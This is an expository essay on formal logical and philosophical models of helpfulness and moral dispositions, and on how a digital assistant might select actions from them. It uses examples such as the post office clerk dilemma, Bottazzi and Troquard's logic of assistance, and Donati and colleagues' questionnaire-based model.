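# Formal models of helpfulness and moral dispositions, and how a machine can choose actions from them

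## What a moral disposition is, and what a machine needs to act on one

A moral disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain morally significant way under certain conditions. For example, helpfulness is a tendency to help when someone is in need. Philosophers have long debated what dispositions are, mostly using examples such as the fragility of glass and the solubility of sugar. Researchers in machine ethics, who study how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways, want to use dispositions to guide a machine's choices. If they can describe a tendency like helpfulness precisely enough, a program could use the description to choose an action, even in a situation nobody had planned for.

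In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers what they would do in thirteen everyday dilemmas, with no correct answer in mind. In one, someone is about to leave a post office when the machine that manages the queue breaks down. A disorderly line builds up, a clerk begins to write out numbered cards by hand, and the person leaving can stop and help or go. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, then used this case in a formal model that covers all the steps from a person's answer to a machine's action. The model is a proposal without experimental results, so how well it would work is still an open question.

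The clerk's cards are a deliberately low-stakes example, because Donati and colleagues are interested in the choices a digital assistant will face on an ordinary day, such as whether to switch off the ad blocker on an independent newspaper's site or turn down the heating to save energy. Much of machine ethics deals instead with weapons, or with cars that must hit one person or another.

### Stimulus and manifestation

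Philosophers usually identify a disposition by its stimulus, the condition that triggers it, and its manifestation, the behaviour that then shows it. A fragile glass shatters (manifestation) when something strikes it (stimulus). A courageous person faces the challenge when there is danger. For helpfulness, the stimulus is someone in need and the manifestation is an act of help.

Real scenes are more complicated than the pair suggests. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) identifies several stimuli in the post office scene: a readiness to leave, a broken machine, a line forming, and a clerk who needs help. The readiness to leave presumably makes helping less likely. The person's action therefore results from several stimuli acting on several dispositions at once, and we can't tell from a single yes or no which disposition prevailed.

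Everyday words also leave the stimulus and the response unstated. "Fragile" doesn't specify striking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists the questions that follow, such as whether twisting also counts as a stimulus, and whether a house of cards that collapses shows fragility or only things that crack do. "Helpful" is surely even less clear, since advice, a loan to a gambler, or a favour nobody wanted may or may not count as help. The philosopher David Lewis suggested first restating the everyday word as an explicit phrase of the form "disposed to do M when C", then analysing the phrase. With "helpful", the first step may be most of the work, because it requires defining both need and help.

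### Why "would" matters

For Lewis's further step, analysing the phrase, there is a standard starting point, the simple conditional analysis. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it in the middle of the twentieth century:

*x has disposition D if and only if x would do M when S.*

Here S is the stimulus and M the manifestation. Donati and colleagues give the analysis in words like these and then print it as a formula:

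D(x) ↔ (S(x) → M(x))

In elementary logic, the single arrow stands for the material conditional, an if-then statement that is false only when S is true and M is false. It is therefore true whenever S is false, whether or not M is true.

Suppose a lighthouse keeper has never met anyone in need. S is false of the keeper, so "if the keeper meets someone in need, the keeper helps" is true, and by the formula the keeper is helpful. But if we replace M with "walks away", the conditional is true for the same reason, so the keeper is also callous. Likewise, a new digital assistant would have every moral disposition, because it has not yet been in any of the situations they concern.

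Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define words like "soluble" in terms of plain observation and logic, tried another definition in the 1920s and 1930s that put the test first: *if* x is put into water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. A dry sugar cube no longer counts as soluble by default, but it doesn't count as insoluble either, since the rule covers only things that have been put into water. Carnap accepted that gap, but many other philosophers found it deeply problematic. The definition is hardly an improvement for anyone building a machine, because the situations that matter most are the ones that haven't come up yet.

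The word "would" solves this problem by making the conditional counterfactual. A counterfactual conditional concerns what would happen if S were the case, whether or not it ever is. Logicians often write it as S(x) □→ M(x). On the usual account, it is true when, among the situations where S holds, M holds in those most like the actual one. Whether the keeper is helpful then depends on what the keeper would do if a boat ran aground below the lighthouse, and the fact that no boat ever has no longer settles the question.

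According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers came to accept that plain if-then logic could not define dispositions, and the counterfactual reading became central from the early 1970s. A digital assistant also needs the counterfactual reading, because it records a user's dispositions in order to apply them in situations the user has never faced. This reading still has counterexamples, in which some outside factor blocks or fakes the manifestation. Donati and colleagues set these aside by assuming that S already includes every relevant condition.

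A disposition concerns what someone would do, so nobody can infer it directly from a record of behaviour, which covers only the occasions when the stimulus actually occurred. Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people more directly what they would do, but the answers are reliable only if people know.

### Strength and robustness

Dispositions concern what would happen, so having one has little to do with how often it shows. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, compare a fragile vase with a well-trained dog. The vase may sit on its shelf for a century without breaking, while the dog sits on command several times a day. Yet the vase may be more strongly disposed to break than the dog is to sit, since a blow would almost certainly break the vase and the dog sometimes ignores the command. Likewise, the number of good deeds someone does is a poor measure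 of their helpfulness, because a nurse meets people in need every hour and a lighthouse keeper hardly ever does.

Helpful people vary in the strength and robustness of their disposition to help, two properties that Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish. *Strength* is how likely the disposition is to show itself under its usual conditions, and *robustness* is how wide a range of conditions it covers. In their example, a dog sits very reliably when its master gives the command but ignores anyone else who gives it, so its disposition to sit is strong but not very robust.

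A disposition can also be robust in some respects but not others. The same dog might sit in all sorts of weather, but only for its master. Which respect matters depends on the purpose. The owner may still call the dog well trained, because other people don't have to manage it. For some purposes, even a weak disposition is enough for the term to apply. A cautious visitor will call a dog aggressive if it has a small but real chance of biting.

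People vary in the same two ways. Someone at a post office might help the clerk nineteen times out of twenty on a free afternoon, but never with a train to catch. Donati and colleagues discuss a similar case, a kind person who becomes short-tempered in a stressful job. They treat the stress as interference that keeps the person's kindness from showing. One could equally say that the kindness is less robust than it looked. The choice of description matters for a machine, because an assistant that records the person simply as "kind" will act kindly on their behalf even in stressful settings where the person would not have. Donati and colleagues assume that people act consistently in similar situations, but admit that the assumption can fail.

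The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed measuring the degree of a disposition by the proportion of cases in which the thing would show the behaviour, out of all the fully specified cases in which the stimulus occurs. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a greater proportion of the cases where something strikes it. This measure makes sense of "more helpful than", which a bare conditional cannot, since a conditional is either true or false. But there are infinitely many possible cases, and no agreed way to weigh the likely ones against the bizarre ones.

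A proportion also fails to distinguish a disposition's strength from its robustness. Suppose half of all commands to sit come from a dog's master. A dog that always sits for its master and never for anyone else sits in half the cases. So does a dog that sits for everyone half the time. Both get the same score, although only the second would ever sit for a stranger.

Donati and colleagues agree that dispositions come in degrees, but each record in their model contains only the option a person would choose in a given situation. A user who would always help and one who would help nine times in ten could therefore have identical records. The researchers mention probabilistic rules and fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, as possible later refinements.

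### From a disposition to an action

To act on a recorded disposition, a machine also needs *action selection*, the step in which an agent picks one action from those open to it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines designed to take ethics into account, distinguishes this step from judging actions. A program that labels actions acceptable or unacceptable and leaves the choice to a human makes judgements but does not select an action.

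To get from the post office to an action, a machine has to do roughly four things.

A machine needs a description of the situation. A person can see that the clerk is struggling, but a program has to receive that fact as an input. If the fact is missing from the description, it can't trigger a disposition to help. About three in four of the surveyed machines needed somebody to prepare the input by hand.

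To act on a moral disposition, a machine needs it in a form it can use, such as a rule, a list of past choices, a quantity to maximise, or the adjusted connections of a neural network.

The machine has to choose from a set of available actions, its *repertoire*, which may be as small as "help" and "leave". A new situation will seldom match a recorded one exactly, so the machine needs some way to decide which old cases are close enough.

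The machine also has to check its choice against limits, such as the law. A designer can put this check at the end, as a veto, or at the start, by removing forbidden actions from the repertoire before the machine chooses. If a veto rejects the choice, the machine has to choose again. Donati and colleagues expect real systems to have non-negotiable limits built in, but their selection procedure does not include this check.

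This doesn't settle whose disposition the machine is acting on. For Donati and colleagues, it is the user's, and the machine is a delegate. It is like the software proxy Alfieri describes in *Exosoul*, which consults a stored ethical profile of its user when a website or an app raises an ethical question. A good delegate is faithful to its user, so if the user is the sort of person who walks past the clerk, the delegate walks past as well. Donati and colleagues accept this openly, comparing their software to a free press, which people can value without approving of everything it prints.

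A designer may instead want the machine itself to be helpful, whoever is using it. The x in the conditional analysis is then the machine, and its disposition depends on what it would do when someone is in need. The machine is no longer judged by its faithfulness to one user, and somebody has to decide what good help is for everyone. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think a program that runs on logical rules has dispositions only in the way a vase is fragile, whereas a system that learns from rewards can acquire something nearer to a trained animal's ability. This difference may matter a good deal for a machine that is meant to be helpful itself, but it seems to matter less for a delegate, which can carry out a person's tendencies by rule without having much character of its own.

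### Hard and soft ethics

The limits on a delegate are usually called hard ethics. The term comes from *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018), which uses it slightly differently. There, hard ethics is moral reasoning that helps to make, shape or change the law, such as the reasoning that helped to dismantle apartheid legislation in South Africa. Hard ethics can therefore require what the law forbids, which Floridi calls the Rosa Parks Principle, after Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics covers what people ought to do over and above existing regulation, and the law already allows whatever soft ethics requires ("ought implies may").

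The researchers working on digital delegates use the words more loosely. Alfieri and colleagues use "hard ethics" to mean compliance with laws and accepted norms, which designers build in for everybody, and "soft ethics" to mean individual preferences within those bounds. By this definition, the post office case is soft, at least where no law obliges a customer to help a clerk. A care robot would need both. Donati and colleagues expect it to keep every patient safe and to adapt to the particular patient, for example by not forcing a pill on someone whose dignity that would injure.

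The looser usage suits engineers because it gives them a fixed boundary and lets each user fill in the space inside it. But it loses the original purpose of Floridi's term "hard ethics". His model case is Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat, yet a delegate built with hard ethics in the engineers' sense would have given it up. Floridi warns against relying on soft ethics where governments disregard human rights, and Donati and colleagues concede that what their software can do for a user depends on the quality of the laws it operates under.

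### Earlier ethical machines

Delegates of this kind are recent. Tolmeijer and colleagues sorted their 48 machines by how they acquired their ethics. In top-down designs, designers translate existing moral knowledge into a program; in bottom-up designs, the machine learns from examples; hybrids combine the two. Most were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrids. The machines used five kinds of technology: logical reasoning, probabilistic reasoning, learning, optimisation, and case-based reasoning, which applies the verdict from similar earlier cases. Logic was the most common, and only about a tenth relied on learning alone. Almost none let the user influence the result, and over half were evaluated informally or not at all. Most drew on moral duties or on calculations of consequences. Virtue ethics, the theory closest to dispositions, would approve of a woman who steps in when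 teenagers harass an old man on the subway, because she shows benevolence and courage. None of the machines used virtue ethics on its own, and Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest this is because it is hard to turn a character trait into instructions.

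## Formal definitions of helping

Building a machine that is disposed to help requires first defining help. Social psychologists usually define it by its result, as whatever gives another person aid or benefit, regardless of the helper's motive. Philosophers have argued over whether people have a duty to help, but they have written little about what help is. Bottazzi and Troquard's *On Help and Interpersonal Control* uses formal logic to define help as making sure that what another person is trying to do succeeds. The person being helped need not ask for the help, agree to it or even notice it.

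### The logic of bringing it about

The definition uses a logic that philosophers have developed over several decades, partly to work out who is responsible for what. It ignores how an agent does something and keeps only the result, so "the clerk writes a numbered card" becomes "the clerk brings it about that there is a numbered card". For each agent i, it adds two operators to ordinary if-then logic:

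E_i p: i brings it about that p.

A_i p: i tries to bring it about that p.

Four rules govern E_i, and *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic* (2015) lists them as the typical core of logics of this kind:

- If i brings it about that p, then p is true.
- Nobody brings about a tautology, which is a statement that logic alone makes true, such as "it is raining or it isn't".
- If i brings about p and also brings about q, then i brings about "p and q".
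- If p and q are logically equivalent, bringing about one is the same as bringing about the other.

Only the last of these rules also holds for A_i, since people can try and fail. Bottazzi and Troquard also don't assume that bringing something about requires trying to, because people can do it by mistake.

The logic has no rule that lets us go from "i brings about p" to "i brings about p or q". Someone who puts a letter in the postbox doesn't thereby bring it about that the letter is in the postbox or in the fire. The rule would also imply that nobody can bring about anything. If q is "not p", anyone who brought about p would also bring about "p or not p", which is a tautology, and nobody can bring about a tautology.

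The logic doesn't represent time, so it can't express that p was false before someone acted and true afterwards. This keeps the logic simple but causes problems later.

### Help as a back-up

The main example comes from the philosopher Dag Elgesem, whose one-year-old son was learning to eat with a spoon. Whenever the boy missed his mouth, Elgesem put the food in for him, so the food was going to end up there either way. When the spoon did reach the boy's mouth, the boy had surely fed himself, even though his father was ready to help. Elgesem used the case against the view that we bring something about only if it might not have happened without us.

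Bottazzi and Troquard are more interested in the father. Throughout the meal, he makes sure of a conditional: if the boy tries to get food into his mouth, there will be food in his mouth. Let a be the father, b the boy, and p "there is food in the boy's mouth". Then a successfully helps b when

E_a(A_b p → p) ∧ A_b p

In words, a brings it about that if b tries to bring about p, then p is true. In addition, b does try. Whatever a brings about is true, so the conditional A_b p → p is true. Since b tries, A_b p is also true, and therefore p is true.

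By this definition, the father is helping even during the mouthfuls when he does nothing, because the definition requires only that he be ready to act. Someone who reaches for their keys while their partner is already unlocking the door is also helping. This is slightly broader than the everyday meaning of "helping", but it suits a machine that spends most of its time on standby.

The arrow in the formula is the same plain if-then that made the lighthouse keeper count as both helpful and callous. It causes fewer problems here because it is inside E_a. While the boy is asleep, "if he tries to eat, he has food in his mouth" is true by default, but it doesn't follow that his father *brings it about*. The formula also describes a single occasion of help, not a tendency to help. To define helpfulness with it, we would have to restore the "would" and say that a helpful person is someone who would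 help in this way if somebody were trying to do something.

A person can also respond to another's attempt by blocking it. Bottazzi and Troquard describe a driver who speeds up slightly whenever the car alongside tries to change lanes. If p is "the other car is in this lane", the driver's part is E_a(A_b p → ¬p), which is the father's part with the opposite result. They call both cases a weak form of control over another person's situation. It is weak because the attempt is still b's own, whereas E_a E_b p would mean that a makes b bring about p.

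The definition also sets a high standard, because successful help must guarantee that the other person's attempt will succeed. Suppose the post office clerk is trying to get the line in order, and a customer writes out ten cards and then leaves while the line is still in chaos. Under the definition, the customer has not successfully helped. Most everyday help only contributes to success, and the logic cannot express partial help.

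### Justified, opportune, decisive and faked assistance

Other kinds of assistance have the same shape with different contents. Bottazzi and Troquard write the general pattern roughly like this:

E_a(trigger → p) ∧ fact

The *trigger* is the condition under which a makes sure that p holds, and the *fact* is what is actually true of b. In successful help, both are "b tries to bring about p".

Assistance is *justified* if the trigger includes b's trying to bring about p. A father who makes sure there is food in his son's mouth whenever the clock strikes noon is not giving justified assistance, because what he does doesn't depend on his son's efforts. Assistance is *opportune* if the fact includes b's trying, so that there is an attempt to assist. It is *decisive* if the fact includes b's not bringing about p himself, as when the son misses his mouth with the spoon. Successful help is always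 justified and opportune, but it need not be decisive.

Assistance is *faked* if the trigger includes b's already bringing about p. This is like a father who promises his son, "If you get the food into your mouth, I'll make sure there is food in your mouth." Bottazzi and Troquard prove that nobody can give faked assistance *effectively*, where "effectively" means that a really brings about the conditional and doesn't just try to. The proof is short:

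1. The assistance is faked, so the trigger implies that b brings about p.
2. Whatever b brings about is true, so the trigger implies p.
3. "Trigger → p" is therefore true by logic alone, which makes it a tautology.
4. The assistance is effective, so a brings about "trigger → p".
5. Nobody can bring about a tautology, so steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

Someone can still *try* to give faked assistance, because the logic has no rule against trying to bring about a tautology. For example, an official could try to ensure that everyone who finds a job without assistance has a job, which is true whatever the official does.

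A similar argument applies to their definition of *strongly decisive* assistance, which requires the fact to imply that p is false. Successful help implies that p is true, so it can never be strongly decisive. We want to say that there was no food in the boy's mouth *until* his father stepped in, but a logic without time cannot express "until".

### Acceptance and paternalism

The philosopher Raimo Tuomela gave a stricter account of help, in which a helps b towards a goal if a intends to contribute to b's achieving it and carries out this intention, and b accepts the contribution. The goal must also be b's own, not one that a forced on b. A typical case is a traveller with too many bags who accepts a stranger's offer to carry one. Tuomela admitted that the account was too strict to cover all help.

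Bottazzi and Troquard drop the requirements that the helper intend to help and that the recipient accept the help. Infants as young as 14 to 18 months will pick up something an adult has dropped, and this may be more of an impulse than an intention. When a football bounces off a defender into the net, the defender helps the attacker without meaning to, and the attacker hasn't accepted any help. The football case is less convincing, because we might equally say that the wind helped the attacker, and that is not the kind of help a theory should be built around.

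Paternalistic help is a better test. In one experiment, when an adult asked for an object that was no good for the adult's purpose, three-year-olds overrode the request in favour of what they thought would work. Tuomela's account doesn't count this as help, because the adult hadn't accepted it. Bottazzi and Troquard's account counts it as help only under some descriptions of what the adult was trying to do. Suppose someone who wants to water the plants asks for a watering can with a hole in it, and a child brings a different can. The child has helped if p, the outcome the person is trying to bring about, is "the plants have water", but not if p is "I have the can I asked for". The logic doesn't determine which p to use, and people who argue about paternalism are often disagreeing about that choice.

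Bottazzi and Troquard also use the word "paternalism" for assistance that ignores what the person is trying to do, such as feeding a child who doesn't want to eat. Their definition doesn't count this as help. A helper may therefore override what people ask for, but not what they are trying to do. Tuomela's condition is probably safer for a machine, because when a user refuses help, the machine is at least as likely to have misidentified the goal as the user is to be stubborn.

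### Help and false belief

A Norwegian television advert for a chocolate bar shows how badly a helper can misread a goal. After a jog, a man stretches with his hands against his sports car, which is parked near a cliff. A passing truck driver, energized by the chocolate, thinks the man is struggling to push the car over the edge, so he stops and pushes it off for him.

There is clearly something helpful about the driver, but the jogger was not trying to get rid of his car. Bottazzi and Troquard deal with such cases by adding an operator for belief, Bel_a, and putting the helper's belief where the attempt used to be:

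E_a(Bel_a A_b p → p) ∧ Bel_a A_b p

In words, a makes sure of p if a believes that b is trying to bring p about, and a does believe this. This again implies that p is true, so the car goes over the cliff. But it no longer implies that b wanted p, so the assistance need not be opportune.

The same formula describes a well-known experiment by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello. An adult carrying magazines bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet, as if trying to put the magazines inside, and a toddler came over and opened the doors. Bottazzi and Troquard point out that the formula applies whether or not the adult was really trying to put the magazines away. The toddler and the truck driver therefore have the same structure of belief and action, but the driver's belief happened to be false. A machine that helps the way the toddler did will eventually act on a false belief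 too.

The trigger can be b's attempt, a's belief in the attempt, or both, and so can the fact, which makes nine combinations. In this table, "yes" means that p is sure to be true:

| a makes sure of p if... | Fact: b is trying | Fact: a believes b is trying | Fact: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| b is trying | yes | no | yes |
| a believes b is trying | no | yes | yes |
| both | no | no | yes |

Bottazzi and Troquard illustrate the combinations with a light that comes on when button 1 is pressed together with either button 2 or button 3. The helper controls buttons 1 and 2, and b tries to turn on the light by pressing button 3. A helper who always presses button 1 ensures that b's attempts succeed, and needs no beliefs to do so. A helper who also presses button 2 when they believe b is trying will turn on the light even if the belief is false, like the truck driver. A helper who presses *only*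 button 1, and only when they believe b is trying, can't turn on the light alone. But b will sometimes press button 3 in vain because the helper hasn't noticed the attempt. This suggests that a machine should leave the last step to the person when a mistake would be serious.

### Agents that adopt goals

An older definition, from 1985, describes the helpful agent instead of the act of help. Cohen and Levesque, in *Speech Acts and Rationality*, wanted to explain how saying "do this" can get someone to do it. For them, x is helpful to y if, for every act a,

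(BEL x (GOAL y ◊(DONE x a))) ∧ ¬(GOAL x ¬(DONE x a)) → (P-GOAL x (DONE x a))

The diamond means "eventually". If x believes that y wants x to do the act at some point, and x doesn't have the goal of *not* doing it, then x adopts doing it as a persistent goal. A persistent goal is one that x won't give up until x believes that it is satisfied or that x can't achieve it. From this definition and some assumptions about sincerity and attention, Cohen and Levesque prove that a helpful hearer eventually does the requested act. A helpful hearer who is told to go jump in a lake doesn't do it, because both sides know that the speaker doesn't mean it.

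This definition only covers things that *y* wants *x* to do. If the clerk has never thought of customers helping, a customer who walks past still counts as helpful. Researchers have disagreed about whether benevolence requires helping without being asked. According to *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, Jennings and Wooldridge define a benevolent agent as one that helps whenever another agent asks, whereas Conte and Castelfranchi require it to adopt others' goals and interests unasked. A digital assistant of the first kind would be easy to ignore, while one of the second kind would have to decide for itself what everyone around it wanted.

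The plain arrow also causes more problems here than in Bottazzi and Troquard's formula, because here it isn't part of a larger formula. Like the lighthouse keeper, an agent from whom nobody wants anything counts as helpful by default. So does an agent whose goal is to avoid doing anything anyone might ask for, since every request conflicts with that goal. Cohen and Levesque describe their conditions as quite simplistic and expect better versions to replace them.

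*The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* argues that a theory of cooperation must not require agents to have a helpful disposition, because the agents it describes are autonomous and may cooperate for their own reasons. A farmer, for example, feeds chickens in order to eat them.

### Helping a thief

Bottazzi and Troquard's formula for successful help places no limit on what the goal p may be or on why the helper cares about it. Feeding chickens counts as long as the chickens are trying to eat, and so does standing beside a burglar, ready to force the lock if the crowbar slips. This matches the ordinary meaning of "help", since an accomplice does help, but a machine that helped whenever it could would also help people commit crimes.

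*A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (Troquard, 2025) accepts this consequence and says that gangsters who act together behave pro-socially within the gang. The paper uses the formula for successful help to define what it means for a group to bring something about. It represents who helps whom as a network that must include every member. The group brings about p if every link in some permitted network is a case of successful help towards p. When three people lift a piano, for example, each helps the other two.

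In the least restrictive version, two people bring about p together if either one successfully helps the other. The burglar and the accomplice therefore bring about the burglary as a pair, which is useful for assigning blame when neither could have done it alone. But if the unlucky defender helped the attacker to score, they also brought about the goal as a pair, which sounds wrong. Troquard lets the designer choose which networks to permit, and requiring help in both directions would avoid this result.

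### Help and a person's options

A definition based on what people are trying to do also leaves out some of the clearest cases of help. Bottazzi and Troquard's opening examples include resuscitating someone after a heart attack. But an unconscious patient isn't trying to do anything, so by their definition nobody can successfully help the patient.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, define assistance by what it does to a person's options. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which asks what people are actually able to do and be. Reading a library book, for example, takes a library within reach, working eyes, knowledge of the language, and a society that lets the reader in. They write this as

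b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for the person's resources, s for the society and c for the person's own characteristics. The function f is one way of using the resources, and b is the resulting bundle of things the person does and is. London and Heidari then define three sets of bundles:

- Q contains every bundle the person could choose.
- Q* contains the bundles in Q that keep the person above a minimum level of each basic capability, such as health, bodily integrity and control over one's surroundings.
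- M contains the best bundles in Q by the person's own considered values.

They compare bundles on each of those values separately, without combining the values into a single score. One bundle beats another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, and M contains the bundles that no other bundle beats. A career in the city and a life near the mountains may both be in M, because neither beats the other.

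An AI system's effect on a person is morally permissible only if it meets two conditions. It must not empty Q*, and for every bundle in M it must leave the person something at least as good. To count as assistance, the effect must also improve either the person's basic capabilities or the best lives open to them. A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for their phone is a benefit, but for most people it isn't assistance. Resuscitation clearly is, whether or not the patient was trying to do anything. The two conditions apply to everyone the system affects, so a machine that helped a burglar would often violate them because of its effect on the householder.

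London and Heidari also say when paternalism is justified. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them, who wants the uptown train, is so absorbed in the conversation that they step onto the downtown one. The other pulls them off. This is justified because four things are true:

- The friend knows what the traveller would choose after proper thought.
- The traveller is unaware of a fact that would change their choice.
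- There is no time to explain.
- The burden of being pulled off a train is small compared with the cost of going the wrong way.

Stopping the whole train would have failed the last test. Bottazzi and Troquard's formula allows us to describe the traveller as trying either to board this train or to get uptown, and the friend helps only under the second description. London and Heidari choose between these descriptions by asking what the traveller values on reflection.

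They want paternalism kept to a minimum, and don't conclude that machines should routinely pull people off trains, because a machine will often misjudge what someone values. They are more comfortable with restrictions that people place on themselves, such as software that someone installs before a night out to stop themselves from sending emails while drunk.

The model also distinguishes several ways apparent assistance can go wrong. Suppose a man installs a monitor in his elderly mother's home. If he does it for her safety, although she cares more about privacy and he could have asked her, it is unjustified paternalism. If he threatens to stop supporting her unless she accepts it, it is coercion, and if he hides how much it records, it is deception. If he does it to make money from the recordings without regard for her interests, it is exploitation. London and Heidari use "domination" for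 the general case, in which one person has enough power over another to get the choice they want, whatever the other person values. The monitor might work identically in each case, so testing the device alone would not tell them apart.

The model separates good help from bad much better than the logical formula does, but it requires far more knowledge about the person. London and Heidari say they don't currently intend anyone to automate the model. They want it to give ethicists and engineers a shared vocabulary.

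### From definition to procedure

Bottazzi and Troquard hope that real software can eventually use their formula. A machine following it would recognise what someone is trying to do, predict whether they will manage it, and secure the result if they won't. In *Eva*, Cohen and Galescu (2023) describe a working dialogue system that does something similar. Eva works out a user's plan, looks for obstacles and tries to remove them.

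In one of Eva's conversations, a user asks whether there are any covid vaccination centres nearby. Eva infers that the user wants to go to one and get a vaccine, so it answers the question and gives directions. If Eva gives this interpretation a probability below 0.6, it asks the user to confirm it. Recognising an attempt is difficult because the same behaviour fits many attempts. The clerk with the cards may be trying to restore order, look busy, or pass the time until closing. Each of these is a separate p in the formula, which gives no way to choose between them, so later approaches infer goals using probability.

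Eva predicts the outcome by checking what the plan depends on. It asks the pharmacy whether vaccine is available, and asks the user's age and occupation to check eligibility. This works because somebody has written down the rules for getting a vaccine, but no such rules exist for when a one-year-old's spoon will miss. A father who grabs the spoon at the first wobble satisfies the formula just as well as one who waits, but his son learns nothing. We could fix this by changing p to "the boy *brings it about* that there is food in his mouth". The father could then still help by steadying the bowl, but putting the food in the boy's mouth would no longer count as helping.

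Securing the result is harder still, because E_a is a guarantee and a real machine can usually only try. Bottazzi and Troquard's weaker version, for attempts, replaces E_a with A_a. They compare it to throwing juggling balls at the light's buttons instead of pressing them, which doesn't guarantee that the light comes on. The formula also leaves out which action the machine should take, since the logic represents only the results of actions. Pulling a friend off a train and stopping the whole train both keep the friend from going the wrong way, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them. A machine needs a way to weigh the costs of different actions. *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) includes both the cost of helping and uncertainty about a partner's plan in the decision to help.

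Eva adopts a user's goals only if they don't conflict with its own goals and obligations. The formula has no such condition, though Cohen and Levesque's definition has a similar one. Eva could therefore refuse to help a burglar, but only if somebody has given it an obligation that covers burglary.

A program could at least do the logical part of the work. The basic logic of E_i and A_i is *decidable*, meaning that a mechanical procedure can always work out in finite time whether a formula is valid, though the time may grow exponentially with the formula's length. Bottazzi and Troquard don't claim that the logic stays decidable when someone adds further rules, such as those for particular kinds of assistance, and each extension would need its own proof. Troquard later showed that the logic of group agency is decidable, using axioms that leave out the rule for combining two results into one.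 But these procedures only work out what follows from statements like "the clerk is trying to get the line in order", and the machine would still need another way to get those statements.

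## Describing situations and recording what a person would do

In Donati and colleagues' model, the designers of a questionnaire describe each situation by hand and give each available action four scores that describe it morally. A user then says what they would do and scores their own reasons. If the user's scores are close enough to the designers', the system records a disposition.

### World settings

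A *world setting* is a list of facts, each marked true or false. Designers choose the facts to suit the application. Donati and colleagues suggest facts such as "dangerous situation" and "presence of desirable object".

Their main worked example is about fruit. There are trees with ripe fruit in a private park, the gate is open, and nobody is around. Do you go in and take one? They describe this setting with five variables, all of them true:

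- private property
- no one observing
- presence of access control
- access control not activated
- presence of desirable object

A setting may leave some variables blank, so a system that can't tell whether anyone is watching doesn't have to guess. Five two-valued variables allow 32 complete settings, and each additional one doubles that number, which gives designers a reason to keep the list short.

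But a short list of variables leaves out details that can change what a person would do. Donati and colleagues describe a variant in which ripe fruit is also lying on the ground, going to waste, and they expect some people who refused before to change their minds. None of the five variables covers fallen fruit, so their values are the same in both scenes and a system would treat the scenes as identical.

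The post office example has a worse gap, because none of its variables represents whether anyone needs help. The variables are "public service place", "readiness to leave", "broken queue management system" and "chaotic situation". Yet Donati and colleagues describe a helpful person as someone who tends to help in every setting where someone needs help. Adding the missing variable would be easy, but somebody has to notice that it is missing.

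### Four scores for an action

The model describes an action by its *action denotation*, which consists of four scores from 1 to 5. They represent how far the action

1. has consequences for other people,
2. has consequences for the person acting,
3. complies with social norms, and
4. complies with the person's own experience and expertise.

The four scores cover consequences and rules, with a social and a personal version of each. Donati and colleagues wanted to represent both consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. Each score can take five values, so there are 5⁴ = 625 possible denotations.

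The same action can deserve different scores in different places. The model therefore has a *denotation map*, a function that takes a setting and an action and returns the four scores. Donati and colleagues give these illustrations:

| Setting | Action | Others | Self | Norms | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post office | Help the clerk | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Private park | Take a fruit | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
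| Private park | Don't take one | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Public park | Take a fruit | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Taking fruit from public property conflicts less with social norms, so the third score rises from 1 to 3 and the others stay the same.

The model also assumes that no two actions in a repertoire have the same scores, because the system later identifies an action by its scores alone. If a customer could help the clerk by writing cards or by directing the queue, and the designers thought both should score (5, 2, 4, 1), they would have to adjust a score or treat the two as one action.

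It isn't clear whether the first score measures how good an action's effect on others is or only how large it is. By definition, the score concerns whether the action has consequences for others. But taking the fruit scores 1 and leaving it scores 5, which makes sense only if a high score means good consequences. In the 2024 version of the model, Donati and colleagues did define the score as the positive effect on others. But in another example in the 2026 paper, a digital assistant can swap its user's place in a queue with that of a person in a wheelchair, and both swapping and doing nothing score 4. That makes sense only if the score measures the size of the effect, good or bad. On that reading, a very kind action and a very cruel one could both score 5, and a machine for choosing helpful actions must be able to tell them apart.

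### The questionnaire

The scores come from the questionnaire by Alfieri and colleagues that contains the post office dilemma. Each of its thirteen scenarios is a few lines long and ends with a yes-or-no question. In one, you find a wallet containing €1,000 and no identification, and the question is whether you hand it in at the nearby police station. In another, your roommate showers every day despite water rationing, and the question is whether you encourage a change of habits. After answering, people rate how much each of the four considerations influenced their choice, from 1 ("very little") to 5 ("very much").

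The questionnaire asks people for their reasons, unlike the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should hit. Moral Machine researchers have to infer people's moral preferences from their choices.

The questionnaire replaced an earlier one, which Alfieri had used to build ethical profiles from traits such as honesty, conscientiousness and narcissism. The earlier questionnaire predicted behaviour poorly. Knowing that someone is "idealistic" or "Machiavellian" was neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting what they would do in a particular situation. Donati and colleagues object to questionnaires about values for another reason. People tend to assume that benevolence is good, so asking how much they value it is partly a leading question.

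Alfieri and colleagues tried out the new questionnaire in Italian. Of 122 participants, 88 finished it, in 26 minutes on average. Some of the answers were:

- 86% would not take the fruit.
- 83 of the 88 would not secretly raise their own exam grades online, even if they were fairly sure of getting away with it.
- 84% would tell an acquaintance about a lie that was damaging their good name.
- Only 10 would give money to Wikipedia, which they consult every day in the scenario.

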